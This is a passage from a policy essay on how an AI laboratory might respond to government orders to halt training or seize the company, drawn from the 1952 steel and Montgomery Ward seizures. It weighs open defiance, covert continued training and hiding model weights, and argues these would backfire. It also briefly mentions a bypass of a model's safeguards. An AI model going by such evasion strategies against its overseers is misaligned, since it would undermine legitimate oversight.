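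These public statements could hurt the laboratory in court, as Ward's applications for scarce goods hurt Ward. Government lawyers could quote a chief executive who had said that someone should be able to stop dangerous training. The laboratory would have a better reply than Ward did, because it had asked Congress to create a power with tests and thresholds, which suggests that officials did not already have that power.

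### Reasons to contest one

Time is the most obvious reason. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and called a delay of six weeks "very substantial". The steel companies won in eight weeks, which was very fast, but a laboratory that won as quickly would still lose more time than Anthropic chose to give up. Ward's litigation over its second seizure took more than ten months. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months. If all the American laboratories had stopped, a suit as long as Ward's could use up most of that lead.

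Investors might object, but perhaps less than executives fear. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale on record. On the day Amodei announced the delay, its shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have liked the delay because the company had chosen it and could end it. They would probably react much worse to an order with no end date. The government could still cite that day's trading to argue that a pause of several weeks does no irreparable harm.

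An AI laboratory would still have to pay for computing during a halt. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* puts Anthropic's obligations at nearly $901 billion by 2045. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and not the best authority on this, but if the figure is right, it averages about $47 billion a year, or $900 million a week. The same article puts annualized revenue at $81 billion at the end of October. A halt to training would not end this revenue at once, because the company could keep selling access to its existing models and might use some of the idle computers to do so. The steel companies had no such income during their strike. The laboratory's revenue would be at risk later, when customers began moving to newer models from competitors that were still allowed to train them.

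A laboratory may also doubt the government's reasons, and the June order gave Anthropic some cause to do so. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that officials ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals after learning of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model it had released a few days earlier. The administration said the order had nothing to do with its other quarrels with Anthropic. But Defense Secretary Hegseth promptly wrote that the episode showed why he had been right to remove Anthropic from his department, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

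Anthropic obeyed the order while arguing against it. In a statement quoted by the blog thezvi, it said that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other companies' public models could find them too. The steel companies did much the same in 1952, but complying was easier for Anthropic because it could restore access as soon as the dispute ended. An official said that fixing the weakness might be enough, but there was no settled procedure for deciding whether it was. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* took the episode as evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation.

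### A halt order on one Monday

Suppose the Commerce Department orders a laboratory to stop training its next model, saying early tests show the model could carry out serious cyberattacks without help. The order cites no clear statute, has no end date and applies only to this company. A week later, the president directs the department to take possession of the whole business, including the model weights.

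The Cairo Review expects the government to move more slowly than this. Officials would first demand information, then require permission for training or release, and then draw the laboratories into classified work. They would consider an outright takeover only if these steps failed or in a crisis, such as the one the hypothetical assumes.

On the first Monday, the laboratory could stop the run, protest in writing and sue the official who signed the order. It should record the harm from the first day, as Walter Watson did for Youngstown, including the weeks lost, the cost of idle computers and any customers who leave. It could also ask the judge for narrower relief than an end to the order, such as permission to continue safety tests and a hearing within days. Its argument that no statute allowed the order would be fairly strong.

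The weakness of obeying a halt order while challenging it in court would be the judge's fear of lifting it by mistake. Judge Pine was willing to risk a steel strike, but strikes were familiar, and Congress had provided a way to deal with them. A judge who let training resume would be relying on experts who disagreed about whether the model was dangerous. He might well leave the order in force while he heard them, even if he doubted that it was legal. The laboratory would then lose time while its competitors kept working, but it would keep its staff, its existing customers and a record of compliance.

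The laboratory could instead announce that the order was illegal and keep training. Avery defied the War Labor Board for months before the government acted against him, but a laboratory with rented computers could not expect such a delay. Officials could ask the cloud company to stop the training run, and it might comply the same day because it would have its own reasons to stay on good terms with them. Some of the laboratory's researchers might also refuse to continue, particularly those who already wanted a pause.

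Open refusal would become much more dangerous once a judge ordered the laboratory to stop. The government would probably ask for such an injunction, as it did against Ward's. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the contempt finding against John L. Lewis and the miners' union, ruling that people must obey a court's order until a court sets it aside, even if the order later proves wrong. An executive could therefore be punished for ignoring the judge even if he was right that the department had no power to stop him.

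A third possibility is to tell the government that training has stopped while secretly carrying on. Neither Ward's nor the steel companies did anything like this, since even Avery refused openly. The two cases therefore offer little direct evidence about covert evasion, but there are good reasons to expect it to go badly:

- Many people would have to know about a large training run, and some of them might think the government was right to stop it.
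- Knowingly lying to federal officials is a crime, and it would probably be no defence that the halt order was invalid.
- Judges can refuse an injunction to a company that has acted dishonestly in the same dispute, so the laboratory might lose a case it would otherwise have won.
- If the model really was dangerous, fewer people would be watching it.

Discovery would also give the government a much stronger reason for a takeover. The Cairo Review lists the events most likely to push Washington towards one, and they include a training run that officials learn about too late.

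### A takeover order on the next

If the laboratory had stopped training as ordered, it could ask why the government also needed to take over the company. If officials answered that they had to protect the weights from theft, the laboratory could offer to accept inspectors or guards, and tell the judge if the department refused. Such bargaining can work even after an order is in force. E. J. Lavino, a Philadelphia firm included in the steel seizure, got some of its properties released by writing to Sawyer. If officials wanted to use the model, the offer would not satisfy them, but they would have to say that they wanted to use it.

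The chief executive could let the officials in under protest and add the takeover to the lawsuit. If they asked him to run the business for them, he could send the kind of reply Sawyer drafted in 1952, which acknowledged the appointment and conceded nothing else. His most urgent request to the judge would be to stop officials from copying the weights, since nobody could undo that. In May 1952 the Supreme Court left Sawyer in possession of the mills but forbade him to change wages. A judge could similarly leave officials in the laboratory's offices but forbid them to copy the weights, alter the model or give it to anyone else until he had ruled.

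The managers would make the takeover easier by cooperating, as the steel presidents did for Sawyer. But if officials told them to retrain the model for work they thought wrong, the managers would have to comply, refuse or resign, a choice the steel presidents did not face. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, it said it would not knowingly provide a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. An executive who took the same view could serve as operating manager for a few weeks while the court considered the case, but perhaps not for a year.

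Managers who openly refused to help would have more power than Avery had if the government wanted new models. Byron replaced store managers with officers who knew retailing, but the army has few officers who can train a leading AI model. If the government only wanted the computers switched off, it would not need the managers' help. Refusal would hurt the company in either case. Ward's kept earning money from hundreds of stores that the army had not seized, but officials would hold everything the laboratory had. Researchers would start leaving while their managers were still arguing, and a court could not order them to come back.

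A researcher who resigns because she won't work for the government withdraws only her own labour, and officials would have great difficulty forcing her to stay. If she instead obstructed them by refusing to return company property or damaging the systems before she left, she could be prosecuted, and the company would find it harder to present itself as the injured party.

Concealing things from officials who had taken possession would be the worst choice. The books that Ward's withheld stopped mattering once the army had them. But if officials discovered that a laboratory had hidden a copy of its weights, they could never be certain that there wasn't another, and no later promise could remove that reason to stay. Concealment would also undermine the company's best claim after the takeover, which is that a judge should make the government account for every copy of the weights that officials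 had made. The company could hardly ask for that if its own account had been false.
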